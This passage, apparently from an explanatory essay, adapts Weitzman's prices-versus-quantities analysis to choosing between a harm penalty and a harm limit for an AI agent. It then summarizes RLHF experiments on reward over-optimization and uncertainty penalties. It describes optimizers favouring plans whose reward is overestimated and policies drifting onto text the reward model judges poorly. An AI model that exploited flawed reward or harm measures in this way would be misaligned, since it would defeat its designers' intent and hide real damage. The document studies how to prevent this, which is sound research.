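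The weight is especially risky when c is small, because a small error in a then greatly changes the harm. With c = 0.5 and d = 1, even real variation gives the weight a disadvantage of 4. Weitzman observed that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can, because the loss from using a price grows without bound as c approaches zero or d becomes very large.

The size of d depends on the kind of harm. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, cites research on climate change, where a few years' emissions are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere. Each extra tonne emitted then does about the same damage, which favours a price. His earlier paper gave the opposite example of a river that a little more pollution would make unfit for swimming. Breakages of cheap stock are probably more like the emissions, and damage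 to a storeroom's only fire door is more like the river.

A designer can also use both a weight and a limit, with the weight applying as long as harm stays below the limit. Weitzman notes that the best such combination does better than a price or a quantity alone, since each is a special case of it. With d = 1, adding a limit of 3.5 to the weight of 4 raises the average from 14 to 14.06 when the variation is real and from 12 to 12.56 when it is error. In the second case, the limit of 3 alone would still be better.

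If the error is in the measured harm instead, the weighted sum does better than the limit. Suppose a sensor reports harm that is too high or too low by 0.5, whatever the robot does. The weighted sum changes by the same amount for every plan, so the robot's choice stays the same. But a limit of 3 then allows an actual harm of 2.5 or 3.5, which lowers the average from 13.5 to about 13.1. This gives some support to Ramirez and colleagues' view that a penalty may suit a harm measure that is only a rough proxy.

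All these calculations assume that the errors are independent of what the agent does. An optimizer choosing among many plans will favour those whose reward the designer overestimates or whose harm the designer underestimates, and optimizing the measured quantities can shift the damage to unmeasured ones. Both the weight and the limit may therefore perform worse than they do in the table.

### Experiments with flawed reward models

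Recent experiments on language models test fixed penalties and limits when the reward is wrong. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained three smaller reward models to imitate it. The researchers then trained Alpaca-7B on the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model.

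The small reward models were unreliable on unfamiliar text. When two responses contained only words that were plausible in context, judging by the reward model's training data, the reward model agreed with the gold model about which was better 76% of the time. For other responses, agreement fell to 58%, not much better than chance. Such responses became more common as training went on.

In the experiment, a fixed KL penalty raised the gold reward reliably only while the model stayed close to its original version. The reward threshold of Moskovitz and colleagues held the measured reward near the intended level, but the gold reward kept changing, because many different policies can earn the same measured reward while producing text of different quality.

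The paper's own method gives the lowest possible value to any word choice that the reward model's training data does not support, and leaves other values unchanged. This is similar to ranking, because the model first stays where the reward is reliable and only then maximizes the reward. The method achieved the highest gold score with all three reward models. However, the gold model is more consistent than human judges would be, and the method assumes that the reward model is accurate on familiar text.

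*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed weight λ to penalize uncertainty in the reward. Its reward model estimates both a reward r and its own uncertainty u, and training maximizes r − λu. With an ordinary reward model, the language model's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then declined. With the uncertainty penalty, the win rate improved for longer and reached a higher peak, but it still declined afterward.

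Neither experiment compares a weight on harm with a limit on harm under the same flawed reward, so neither tests the calculation adapted from Weitzman. But one of Sun and colleagues' checks shows which errors an uncertainty penalty can catch. They reversed a growing share of the human preferences in the training data. The model's uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell because the model became confident in the reversed preferences. An uncertainty penalty can therefore discourage an agent from relying on noisy or unfamiliar rewards, but gives little protection when the data are consistently wrong. For example, if every record of Diverted showed one breakage, the robot would have no reason to be uncertain about it.
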